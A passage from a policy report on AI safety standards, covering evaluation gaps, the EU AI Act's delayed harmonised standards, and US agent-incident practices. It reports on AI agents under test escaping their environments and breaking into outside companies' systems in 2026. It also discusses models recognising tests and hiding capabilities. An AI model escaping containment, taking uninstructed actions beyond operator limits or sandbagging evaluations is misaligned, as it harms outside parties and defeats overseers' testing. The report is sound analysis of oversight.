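Immature measurement is the main reason for this pattern. Knowledge of chemistry and biology can be tested with a set of questions, and reporting rules for such tests came first. Question sets are poorly suited to testing for deception and loss of control, and the table lists no published method for either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most standards for managing AI risk predate today's general-purpose systems and that fast technical change has prevented a stable scientific consensus. It also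 describes frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, because what a system can do depends on its prompts, tools and surrounding software.

Immaturity can't explain every omission. The International Network also left out automated tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, which companies and research groups had been running for years. AILuminate had been grading chatbots on such refusals since 2024. Laboratories also already measure how well models hack or complete long tasks on their own, although they disagree about method.

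The need for secrecy explains why standards leave out test content, but it is a poor reason to leave out the method. Publishing the questions and answers from a serious biological weapons test could reveal the knowledge the test was meant to guard. STREAM sets out what to report about such tests and allows developers to black out dangerous parts of a sample question. In July 2026, NIST also launched a programme that tests models on data it keeps hidden, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government. A standards body can therefore publish its rules while keeping its questions secret, so the White House's silence about its whole framework goes further than protecting the questions requires.

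Limited scope explains many of the "absent" entries. The White House order doesn't mention manipulation because it concerns cybersecurity, and STREAM's developers had limited capacity to cover more subjects. This explanation is reassuring only if someone else covers the missing subject, and the EU Code is the only document in the table that names manipulation. A developer that hasn't signed it could follow all the others and never test for manipulation.

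Disagreement among members is the hardest explanation to check, because committees and government networks rarely publish who objected to what. There is indirect evidence that agreement matters. McCaslin and colleagues started with chemical and biological risks partly because dangerous thresholds appeared to have more consensus there than in many other areas. Ziosi and colleagues treat lack of consensus as a separate problem from conflict with established risk management and from poor implementation. This evidence doesn't show that a member blocked a test of deception or autonomous action, and it would be a mistake to assume one did, since the technical difficulties are enough to cause delay.

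Some tests are also dangerous to run, an obstacle that the four explanations don't quite capture. A chatbot that answers a chemistry question badly only produces text, but an agent with hacking tools can damage real systems if the test environment has a security flaw, as happened in 2026.

### Did standards follow the 2026 incidents?

In summer 2026, agents under test escaped their test environments and broke into outside companies' systems. Stanciuc notes that the White House completed its framework only weeks later. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. The dates give mixed support for the idea that officials were reacting to the break-ins.

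| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The White House's AI Action Plan asks NIST to build AI into existing incident-response guidance |
| 14 May 2026 | NIST holds a workshop on AI incidents |
| 2 June 2026 | The White House orders tests of hacking ability |
| Summer 2026 | Agents under test break into outside systems |
| By 1 August 2026 | Agencies complete the hacking framework |
| 16 October 2026 | NIST, NSA and CISA issue their practices |
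| 2 November 2026 | NIST publishes its report on the May workshop |

The government had therefore put both subjects on its agenda before the summer. More than 400 people attended the May workshop, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), and they discussed attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants said an agent with access to many connected services is difficult to contain, and that investigators may struggle to reproduce an incident because an AI system can respond differently under similar conditions.

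The incidents probably influenced what the October document covers. Its title limits it to training and evaluation, where the incidents occurred, while the workshop had a much wider scope. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that CISA said the guidance was aimed particularly at unreleased, cutting-edge agents with reduced safeguards. The agencies also tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", which might have read as speculation a year earlier. Still, no official source says how much of the text the agencies wrote or changed because of the incidents.

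Guidance on containing AI agents lagged behind practice more clearly than guidance on testing them did. Engineers normally want safety rules before they start a test, but developers were already giving agents hacking tasks when the only official advice on containing them came from ordinary cybersecurity.

### What the October practices cover

The ten practices run from preparation to public reporting. Developers should give an agent only the access it needs, let it connect only to approved addresses, and use disposable computer infrastructure. They should watch for unexpected activity, be able to shut agents down quickly, and check that the containment works before restarting them. They should also report incidents and near misses voluntarily to NIST and the NSA.

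Coverage depends on the definition of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator has set. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Suppose a hospital lets its chatbot book appointments, and the chatbot starts reading staff payroll files on its own. That could be a control incident. But if a patient's malicious message tricks the chatbot into reading the same files, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so the definition doesn't apply, even though the damage is identical.

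This distinction helps researchers who want to know how often agents stray on their own, but it helps the people affected much less. In an opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) complains that the playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The practices call for developers to coordinate with affected parties and set up channels for outsiders to report problems, but they are voluntary, so a company that receives no warning can't enforce them.

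The agencies ask each organisation to set its own severity scores for incidents, and list common scores as future work. Until they agree on those, one developer may record an incident as minor when another would call it serious. Their list of future work also includes guidance on the use of AI systems to attack the controls around critical systems. According to ExecutiveGov, later phases may address the training and evaluation of agentic AI more generally.

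The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the October document the first government effort to inform designers and users about reducing the risks of AI agents. That may be true of incident response, but NIST's January draft had already included agents in its advice on benchmarks. The October document doesn't provide a test of how likely an agent is to cause an incident, so a developer can follow all ten practices without estimating that probability.

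Under an accord with the Trump administration, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to set minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start a month before those standards are due, and until then they would have to decide for themselves what counts as adequate.

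### When a weak test is worse than a gap

Standards committees may sometimes be right to leave out a dangerous capability. If a committee publishes a poor test for one, developers may treat a pass as permission to remove safeguards. If the standard instead states openly that it doesn't cover the capability, developers have no pass to cite. Whether the poor test does more harm than the gap depends on what developers would have done without the test.

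Suppose ten of 100 new models could give serious help with a biological weapon, and a weak test catches five of them and raises no false alarms. Developers keep strong safeguards on the five models the test catches and drop them from the rest, so the five dangerous models it misses reach the public without safeguards.

If every developer would otherwise have kept safeguards on every model, the test has made things worse, because no dangerous model would have been released without them. If no developer would have kept them, the test has cut the number of dangerous models released without safeguards from ten to five. In general, the test does harm when the share of developers who would have kept safeguards anyway is greater than the share of dangerous models it catches. A test that catches half the dangerous models therefore does harm if more than half of developers would have kept safeguards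 without it.

This comparison assumes that developers relax their safeguards when a model passes. If they keep their safeguards whatever the score, even a weak test can only add information. The comparison also leaves out the cost to developers of keeping safeguards on the 90 harmless models.

The objection is strongest where a model can easily score low for reasons other than lacking the capability. Testers may have done too little to elicit it, or left on a safeguard that attackers can remove. The model may also recognise the test and hide what it can do. This is a particular problem for tests of deception, because the models best at deceiving people may be the most likely to pass. A standard that set a pass mark for deception today could therefore reward deception.

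The objection is much weaker when a model fails an easy test despite serious elicitation, as in STREAM's example of laboratory questions, because that result does rule out some capabilities. The objection also doesn't justify leaving a subject out of a standard altogether. A committee that has no reliable test for deception can still list deception as untested in the scope clause.

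## What happens when a law relies on an unfinished standard?

A committee can publish a standard that lists a subject as untested. Such a gap is harder for legislators to accept when their law relies on the standard, because companies then have a legal duty but no agreed way to show that they have met it. The European Union faced this problem with its AI Act, and in 2026 it postponed the Act's main duties by 12 to 16 months.

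### How the European mechanism works

The AI Act leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission requests. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply.

1. The law sets essential requirements. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that employers use to choose staff, these are in Articles 9 to 15. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, but gives no figure.
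2. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request. CEN-CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2026) describes this request as a precondition for citation.
3. The two bodies' joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes the standards. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers but don't draft.
4. The Commission checks the published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it.
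5. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts a company's compliance has to disprove it. Companies don't have to follow the standard, but those that don't must demonstrate compliance another way.

Sellers of standards sometimes advertise a presumption of conformity before the Commission has cited the standard. BSI, the British standards body, announced its edition of the first AI Act standard on 23 July 2026. *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (BSI, 2026) described the edition as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The Commission didn't cite the standard until nearly three months later.

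### How a gap limits the presumption

The presumption of conformity applies only to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act, so a company can look up which requirements the presumption covers.

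Suppose the hospital's chatbot is a medical device that counts as high-risk. Its maker follows EN 18286, the quality management standard, and an inspector finds that 2 percent of the chatbot's answers are harmful. Because EN 18286 covers processes and not performance, following it creates no presumption that 2 percent is acceptable. The maker has to defend that figure with its own tests, and the inspector may disagree.

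Even for quality management, the extent of the presumption of conformity needs checking. The Commission's request describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. A company should therefore read the annex before it bases any claim on EN 18286.

When a standard openly leaves out a legal requirement, the company must still prove that it meets that requirement. A weak clause can do more damage, because a company that follows it is presumed to comply. If an accuracy standard only required companies to choose a measure and report the result, and its annex matched that clause to Article 15, an authority would have to prove that a chatbot with poor results does not comply. The main safeguard is the Commission's review of a standard before citing it. The Commission's request also asks for testing procedures and "objectively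 verifiable criteria", but only "where applicable".

### The ten requested subjects

The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays" in September 2024. In June 2025, the Commission replaced the request and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks later. No harmonised standard was ready by then.

EN 18286 appeared first, in July 2026, more than ten months late. The Commission could not use ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard, as it was because it found that the standard's goals and definitions didn't match the Act. The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), and announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma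 armonizada* (2026).

In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, listed the other requested standards as under development. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the logging part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) had gone out for enquiry, the main ballot, in May. The cybersecurity draft had too, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026), a catalogue entry that gives 27 August 2025 as the due date for that step. The table shows the latest recorded stage for each subject, as of dates between May and October 2026. "prEN" marks a draft.

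| Requested subject | Main document | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent to enquiry, May 2026 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | Under development |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to enquiry, May 2026 |
| Transparency for users | prEN 18229-2 | Under development, German draft edition dated January 2027 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Under development |
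| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 (planned) | German project opened August 2026 |
| Robustness | None in the Luxembourg list | Unclear |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Sent to enquiry, May 2026 |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited, October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Under development |

Standards for accuracy and robustness seem to be furthest behind, and these subjects depend most on test methods. The Luxembourg list includes only major standards, so it may omit an existing robustness project. It does include a draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems. That draft might help with a chatbot that examines photographs of rashes, but not with one that answers typed questions. ISO and IEC are working on a separate standard for evaluating systems that process language.

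JTC 21 finished EN 18286, which covers how a company runs its processes, well before any document on how accurate the company's product has to be. This order fits the pattern in earlier standards. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as one part of a broader suite.

### What CEN-CENELEC did to speed up the work

According to slides in a Council of the EU working paper, the standards were delayed because they were technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard.

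On 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC postponed new AI projects outside the Commission's request. The pause would last until the requested standards had been through enquiry and the working groups had dealt with the comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Two weeks later the boards adopted stronger measures, set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and allowed it to publish a draft straight after a successful enquiry, without the usual formal vote.

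Several committee members warned that the change could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) also reports opposition from several of the key people involved. CEN-CENELEC replied that the working groups would still see each draft for final comments, and that the public enquiry would stay open to all national members and stakeholders.

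If JTC 21 skips the formal vote, it will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. A hospital might point out during the enquiry that a test misses dangerous medical advice, and the Commission could still cite the standard before anyone fixes the test. JTC 21 apparently didn't skip the vote for EN 18286. The enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 (Adam Leon Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*), and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June.

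JTC 21 also moved content between documents. It originally planned a single "trustworthiness framework" for logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, according to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*. By the time Serbia's standards body, ISS, published its entry for *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, part 1 covered only logging, transparency and human oversight. JTC 21 later gave each of those three topics its own part.

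The German standards institute DIN's page still lists part 2 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* under the title "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes a document about transparency. Accuracy has moved to part 4, for which DIN opened its project on 4 August 2026.

The October measures can't explain all of this, because DIN had opened its project on part 2 five weeks before the boards adopted them. The later move of accuracy to part 4 may have been meant to keep it from delaying the other subjects, but that is an inference from the dates. The public has little chance of checking, because only participants receive the committee's minutes. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, questioned the transparency of the process and reported that the Commission had cited data protection and copyright when it refused to share the minutes more widely.

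### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, postponed the high-risk duties when it took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first of them would have applied. The duties for systems with listed uses, such as employment, education and border control, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

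Late standards were an official reason for the delay. The second recital of the law, on EUR-Lex, cites the "delayed preparation of standards". The version in a Council of the EU document (2026) also cites a delay in setting up national arrangements for supervision and assessment. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026), gives the same two reasons and says several member states were late in appointing authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that assess products. Late standards were a major cause but not the only one, so finishing them on time might not have kept the original date.

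The postponement roughly restores the original preparation time. Under the old plan, companies would have had 11 months between the August 2025 deadline for standards and the first high-risk duties. Under the 2025 measures, CEN-CENELEC aimed to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. If they all appeared by the end of December, companies would again have 11 months.

That now looks optimistic. EN 18286 took 50 weeks from the start of its enquiry to citation. At the same pace, the drafts that went to enquiry in May 2026 would be cited in April or May 2027, about seven months before the first duties apply. If the transparency enquiry starts in January 2027, citation would come in the second half of December, just after the duties begin. The accuracy standard would probably be cited even later. Skipping formal votes could save some time but would leave comments for a later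 version.

The Commission's request also expires on 28 February 2027, before any of these estimated dates. If the request must still be valid when a standard is cited, the Commission will have to extend it, as it did in 2025.

### Arguments for and against the delay

Without the delay, companies would have faced duties before anyone had settled the technical specifications or finished setting up enforcement. A chatbot maker could have paid to develop its own way of showing that its product was accurate, then paid again when the standard required a different one. In a country with no notified body, a company that needed an outside assessment might have had to find an assessor abroad or keep its product off the market, even if the product was safe.

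But people who apply for jobs or cross borders must wait 16 more months for the Act's protection from badly made systems, and some may wait longer. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules apply to systems already in service before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could install hiring software in November 2027 and keep it outside the rules by not changing its design significantly. How long such software stays exempt depends largely on whether authorities treat a new model as a significant change in design.

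The delay also applies to all high-risk duties alike, although some depend on standards more than others. A company can keep logs or give users instructions without a European standard, even if it isn't sure of the exact format. Showing an "appropriate" level of accuracy is much harder without an agreed way to measure it. Legislators could have started the simpler duties in 2026 and postponed the rest. Companies would have had to comply in stages, but people affected by the systems would have had some protection sooner.

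A delay can also weaken the incentive to finish the standards, because some companies that send experts to the committees benefit when the duties start later. The Commission originally proposed linking the start date to the availability of standards or other support, which would have given those companies more reason to delay. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so if JTC 21 is late again, the duties will begin without some of the standards unless legislators postpone them a second time.

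### What a US state auditor would check

Some US state legislation relies on audits. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. A buyer can use a registry to identify auditors, but also needs to know what standard they use to assess a company.

If an audit law requires auditors to judge a developer against its own safety policy, the result depends on how much that policy promises. Suppose one developer promises to ask its model ten questions about weapons and does so. Another promises 1,000 questions and a human uplift study, but finishes the study late. The first passes and the second fails, although the second has learned far more about its model. If the law instead lets auditors choose the criteria, developers can shop around for a lenient auditor.

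Naming a standard in the law would avoid both problems, but legislators have few to choose from. In late 2026, an auditor could use ISO/IEC 42001 to judge a company's processes and STREAM to judge its reports of chemical and biological tests. The auditor would still have no agreed limit on the capabilities the company's model may have.

States also have to decide whether to name a particular edition of the standard. A law tied to one edition may require auditors to use an outdated test. If the law refers to the latest edition instead, a private committee can change what the law requires without a vote in the legislature.

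### Four remedies

Waiting is the simplest remedy and works best when a standard is nearly finished. JTC 21's drafts on logging and risk management have already gone to enquiry, so a limited delay gives companies something definite to prepare for. But work on accuracy is at an early stage, so nobody can say with much confidence how long to wait for it.

The regulator can also write an interim specification. Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. Companies that follow them are also presumed to comply, and those that don't must show that their own solutions are at least equivalent. The Ombudsman asked the Commission whether it would consider using common specifications to replace deficient standards.

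Common specifications could break a committee deadlock or fill a gap that the committee ran out of time to address. They are less useful when no reliable test exists, because the Commission would rely on the same immature science as JTC 21. They may also cost companies money if the eventual standard takes a different approach.

Codes of practice suit subjects that change quickly, since their drafters don't need a series of national ballots. The Commission published a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content before the related duties began on 2 August 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. The EU's code for general-purpose AI models also names dangerous capabilities that the ten requested subjects don't mention. But the Commission says codes don't give the presumption of conformity, so a company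 that follows a code carries more legal risk than one that follows a harmonised standard.

Finally, a legislator can impose duties that apply without any standard. The Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties partly because standards were missing, also created a duty of this kind. From 2 December 2026, it bans placing AI systems on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent them from creating sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies, authorities and eventually courts will have to work out what "reasonable" means.

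Open-ended duties are easiest to defend when people can recognise the harm, as they can with such images. They work less well for accuracy, because a company may not know whether 98 percent is enough until an authority objects. Legislators can reduce that uncertainty by requiring actions instead of results, such as testing a chatbot before release, keeping the records and reporting serious incidents. An authority can enforce those duties while JTC 21 is still working on how to measure accuracy.

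## What should a first AI safety standard contain?

A first standard has to leave something out, and people who work on AI evaluation disagree about what should go in first. Their five main answers are a narrow core of tests that already work, reporting rules, organisational processes, the most serious risks, and no fixed standard until the science matures. They rarely reply to each other directly, but their reasons for one choice usually imply an objection to the others.

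### Five answers

A narrow core would contain only tests that different laboratories can already repeat. NIST and the International Network started this way, with automated benchmarks. According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), NIST's plan for AI standards lists shared testing practices among the subjects "ready for standardization". A narrow core would let a hospital compare results this year, whereas if everyone waits, each seller will choose its own test. Its supporters can object that reporting rules let a company publish a poor test in full, that process standards provide little information about the product, and that a test for a grave risk is of little use if two laboratories get different answers.

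Others would begin with reporting rules, as STREAM does for weapons-related tests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly suggests that institutions begin with guidelines for randomised trials, including human uplift studies, and later turn some of these into formal requirements, such as registering a trial's plan in advance or reporting a minimum set of facts.

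The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* also starts with general advice and promises more detail later. It suggests publishing some test questions and hiding the rest, so outside experts can judge the test but developers can't train on all of it. It notes that researchers have little scientific consensus to draw on. On this view, a committee that fixes a core early may standardise a bad test before anyone has seen enough reports to notice.

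ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, focuses on organisational processes. A certified organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, carry out internal audits, and have its managers review the results. These duties apply to both hiring tools and chatbots, so ISO and IEC don't need to revise them for each new model.

Engineers who think a final test comes too late make the best argument for starting with processes. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in tests. They favour safety cases over fixed rules for those decisions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting, and developers keep it up to date until they retire the system. They also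 warn of "paper safety", in which documents rubber-stamp a decision. A management-system certificate carries the same risk.

Others would start with the gravest risks, even if the tests are imperfect. The EU Code of Practice already calls for developers to assess four of them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends putting security requirements in place before vulnerable systems are widely used. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend designing each test around a specific threat, although they acknowledge that there is no agreement on what makes an evaluation good. A society may not recover from a biological attack, whereas a hospital can learn from mistakes in booking appointments. On this view, a narrow core takes up scarce experts' time with lesser harms, and a process standard lets a well-run company release a dangerous model.

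DualChem is an imperfect test for a grave risk. Scale AI developed it with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and its developers keep the questions secret. Scale tested about 30 models. Their accuracy was generally about 50 percent, and the best reached about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous, which is useful evidence about safeguards. But Scale also wanted to study how much a novice gains from a model, and a set of questions can't show whether a novice could use the answers.

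How much a test's imperfection matters depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts Righetti, who assumes policymakers will need to prove a model dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". An inconclusive test holds a model back if the burden is on developers, but not if it is on policymakers.

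The last group doubts that the science can support a fixed standard yet. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls current benchmarks an "incomplete and unreliable basis" for judging whether a system is safe to release, partly because they don't estimate how likely real harms are. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a proposal about a large machine-learning conference, notes that the EU AI Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, but questions what qualifies and finds no biosecurity evaluation that commands consensus. Both papers give reasons to fear that a standard written now would lock in the wrong methods, though neither says that committees should publish nothing.

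### Do partial standards mislead, and do later versions arrive?

People who favour a narrow core have to assume that readers won't take it to cover more than it does. But Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) warn in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that standards could create a false sense that companies are managing AI risks, and so reduce vigilance and investment elsewhere. *AI Security Priorities* raises a similar concern about standards that check separate controls without checking how they work together.

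Nobody, including Abdu and Jacobs, seems to have measured how often buyers misread an AI standard, but there is an indirect hint from insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap proves little. Still, if people who assess risk for a living overrate their customers' controls, a hospital's purchasing department could easily do the same. How often buyers misread a standard matters because, in the staged-release example, even modest false reassurance greatly weakened the case for publishing early.

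Evidence from other fields suggests that later versions of standards often arrive, but slowly. A committee proposed the TOP Guidelines, which promote openness in research, in 2015. Thousands of journals and organisations adopted them, but a substantially updated version came only in 2025. Electrical safety standards have moved faster. According to Trout and colleagues, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing body that insurers founded in 1894, began in 1995 to investigate devices that cut the power when wiring sparks. It had a standard by late 1996, and the US electrical code required the devices from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though a fall over 23 years could have many causes.

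A later version can also be weaker than the one it replaces. Google DeepMind's safety framework once illustrated a threshold for automated AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, which an outsider could have tried to check against data. The next version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without specifying how much acceleration counts.

### Can anyone check flexible wording?

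Those two versions come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from SaferAI, studied the frameworks in which 12 AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them.

Stelling and colleagues wrote 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored every framework on each criterion, from 0 percent for no mention to 100 percent for an exemplary commitment, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the four parts, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed all 780 scores.

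Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best framework on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
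| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The table gives some support to two of the five answers. Good governance practices exist, probably because companies can copy them from banks and nuclear operators, so a first standard could reasonably require them. Even the best commitments combined reach only 39 percent on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that mature methods for it may not exist yet, which favours leaving that part of the standard open.

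Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often promise to develop a safeguard later instead of specifying it in advance. For the risk of losing control of an AI system, Google DeepMind said it was "actively researching approaches", without naming them or saying when they might be ready. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6 percent. They conclude that this practice limits what outsiders can assess before a risk materialises. If a company promises a suitable safeguard by the time its model needs one, outsiders can't tell whether it is on course to keep that promise.

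Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may still suit a company that is learning to manage new risks. But it suits regulators less, and the EU Code and California's SB 53 now rely on such company frameworks. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* likewise argues that outsiders could verify company policies more easily if the conditions that trigger safety measures were less ambiguous.

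The scores measure only what companies wrote, not what they do or whether it works. Because the scoring penalises flexible wording, a low score isn't independent evidence that flexible wording leads to worse decisions. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The study scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not the February 2026 version, which dropped the company's unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic explained that change at length, so a company can weaken a commitment and still tell outsiders why.

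### The proposal for an EU taskforce

A standard can name exact methods and still keep up with AI if somebody updates it often enough. Paskov and colleagues proposed a taskforce of independent experts to do this for evaluations of general-purpose AI in the EU. It would publish new standards about every 12 months, or sooner after an alert, and would also vet outside evaluators. They wanted its standards to promote four qualities:

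- **Internal validity** means that the result is true within the test and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. If a hospital's booking agent scores well only when the tasks come in a certain order, the score reflects the order. A standard could require testers to randomise it and to run enough trials.
- **External validity** means that the result is a good guide to what happens outside the test. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but didn't account for users who cheaply remove its safeguards. Paskov and colleagues therefore consider the result a poor guide to real risk.
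- **Reproducibility** means that somebody with the same data, code and settings gets consistent results. Testers would have to document their methods and share code and data securely.
- **Portability** means that different organisations can run the test on their own equipment without rebuilding it. Shared software helps, such as Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute.

Tests that are easy to share and repeat can be less realistic. A simulated hospital with ten patients, for example, leaves out the cancelled clinics and misspelt names that make real bookings hard. A committee that wants a core of repeatable tests will tend to accept the loss of realism, while one that starts with the gravest risks may prefer a realistic test that few laboratories can run.

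The EU Code of 2025 asks for all of these qualities except portability. Paskov and colleagues wrote partly for the people drafting the Code, but these ideas are common in research, so the overlap doesn't show that the proposal influenced it. The Code didn't create the proposed taskforce to turn these qualities into specific, regularly updated methods, and the EU doesn't seem to have set one up separately.

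Paskov and colleagues warn that the taskforce they propose might struggle to match industry salaries, get slowed down by its own procedures, or burden evaluators so much that they stop trying new methods. They therefore suggest also considering other approaches, such as regulating outcomes, sharing test facilities, and paying people who find new risks.

### What an insurer needs from a standard

Insurers have a direct interest in the content of standards because they pay for some of the harm. For Trout and colleagues, a standard for managing risk is credible only if it actually reduces harm. They add three conditions:

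- Its requirements must change as fast as the technology. Otherwise they have to stay abstract, which gives companies and auditors little guidance.
- It must be broad enough to cover the system's safety and security as well as the company's governance, from design to monitoring after release.
- Its evidence must be strong enough to expose poor work and attempts to game the standard.

They compare four documents, using hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact, as a test case.

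| Document | First release | Revision | Sets performance limits | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Probably every five years | No | Not mentioned; organisations define their own checks |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | 2023 | Every few years | No | Recommends safeguards |
| STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance | 2025 | Unknown | No | Falls under a general check on outputs |
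| AIUC-1 | 2025 | Quarterly | Yes | Specifies safeguards and requires outside tests |

AIUC-1 meets the conditions best, but the lead author and several co-authors work for the company that maintains it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. They disclose this and also describe the standard as rigid, burdensome and somewhat changeable. A hospital that compares a January certificate with an October one may be comparing results under different rules. ISO/IEC 42001 avoids that problem by specifying much less. It requires organisations to test reliability but lets them decide what is good enough.

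Insurers also have reasons to keep a standard balanced, according to Trout and colleagues. Their customers dislike irrelevant requirements, but liability insurers must also consider the people those customers might injure. They have less reason to consider harm that nobody can sue over or that is too large to insure. Trout and colleagues say that risks such as biological weapons and loss of control will need other arrangements, including government backstops. A standard shaped by insurers may therefore work well for booking errors but leave the gravest risks to others. Trout and colleagues also warn legislators against locking a premature or slow-moving standard into law.

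### Worked example: a first standard for AI agents

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). Suppose a committee wants to write a first standard for testing agents such as the hospital's, which reads patient records and books appointments. For each of ten candidate items, it asks how severe the possible harm is, whether two laboratories would get similar results, and how much extra harm would follow if users trusted an agent that had wrongly passed.

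The committee requires an item if laboratories can repeat the test and a wrong pass would add little harm. If they can repeat the test but a wrong pass would add substantial harm, the committee asks only for a report, so that nobody can claim a pass. It also asks for a report if nobody can repeat the test but the possible harm is severe and a wrong pass would add little to it. It defers everything else. Another committee might judge repeatability or harm differently.

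| Item | Severity | Repeatable? | Cost of a wrong pass | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record of the version, tools, permissions and limits on each run | Low | Yes | Low | Required |
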